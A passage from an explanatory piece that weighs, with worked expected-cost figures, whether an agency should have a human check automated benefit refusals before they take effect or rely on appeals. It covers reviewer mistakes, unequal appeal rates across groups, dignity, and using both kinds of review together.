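The formula includes the errors a reviewer corrects but leaves out the correct decisions she reverses. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a paper about AI models that review other models' proposals, points out that limiting what a reviewer may change reduces both kinds of reversal. If the reviewer in the benefit example also reversed 10% of the correct refusals, at £1,000 per mistake, the average loss would be £95 per case. The advantage of checking first would fall from £151.20 to £56.20, barely more than the cost of checking. Appeal officers also make such mistakes, but only in the cases that reach them.

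The average chance of appealing can also hide large differences between people. Suppose half of the wronged claimants appeal 35% of the time and the other half 5%. The average is still 20%, so the formula gives the same answer. But appeals would correct 28 of every 100 errors in the first group and only 4 in the second. If the people who rarely appeal are also poorer or sicker, the formula understates the case for checking first, because their losses are probably larger than average. An agency that knows this can run the formula separately for each group.

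The formula also leaves out dignity. It implies that the benefit of an appeal triples when the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, but the job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues valued an appeal about equally at both rates, perhaps partly as a matter of respect. Any value assigned to dignity in the formula would be arbitrary. An agency could instead require human review before certain decisions take effect, such as those that would cost someone their home, whatever the calculation shows.

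Finally, the formula treats the two kinds of review as alternatives, although an agency can use both and the law often requires it to keep the appeal. The value of adding a prior check to an existing appeal is *eq*[*L* − *ar*(*L* − *I*)], or £162.72 per refusal in the original example. That is more than before, because people whose errors slip past the check can still appeal. Adding an appeal to an existing check is worth only £11.52 per refusal, but it corrects about three more errors in every 1,000 refusals, each worth £3,600 to the person concerned. These figures assume that people appeal just as often after a human has checked their case, but a claimant who learns that an official agreed with the software may well give up.
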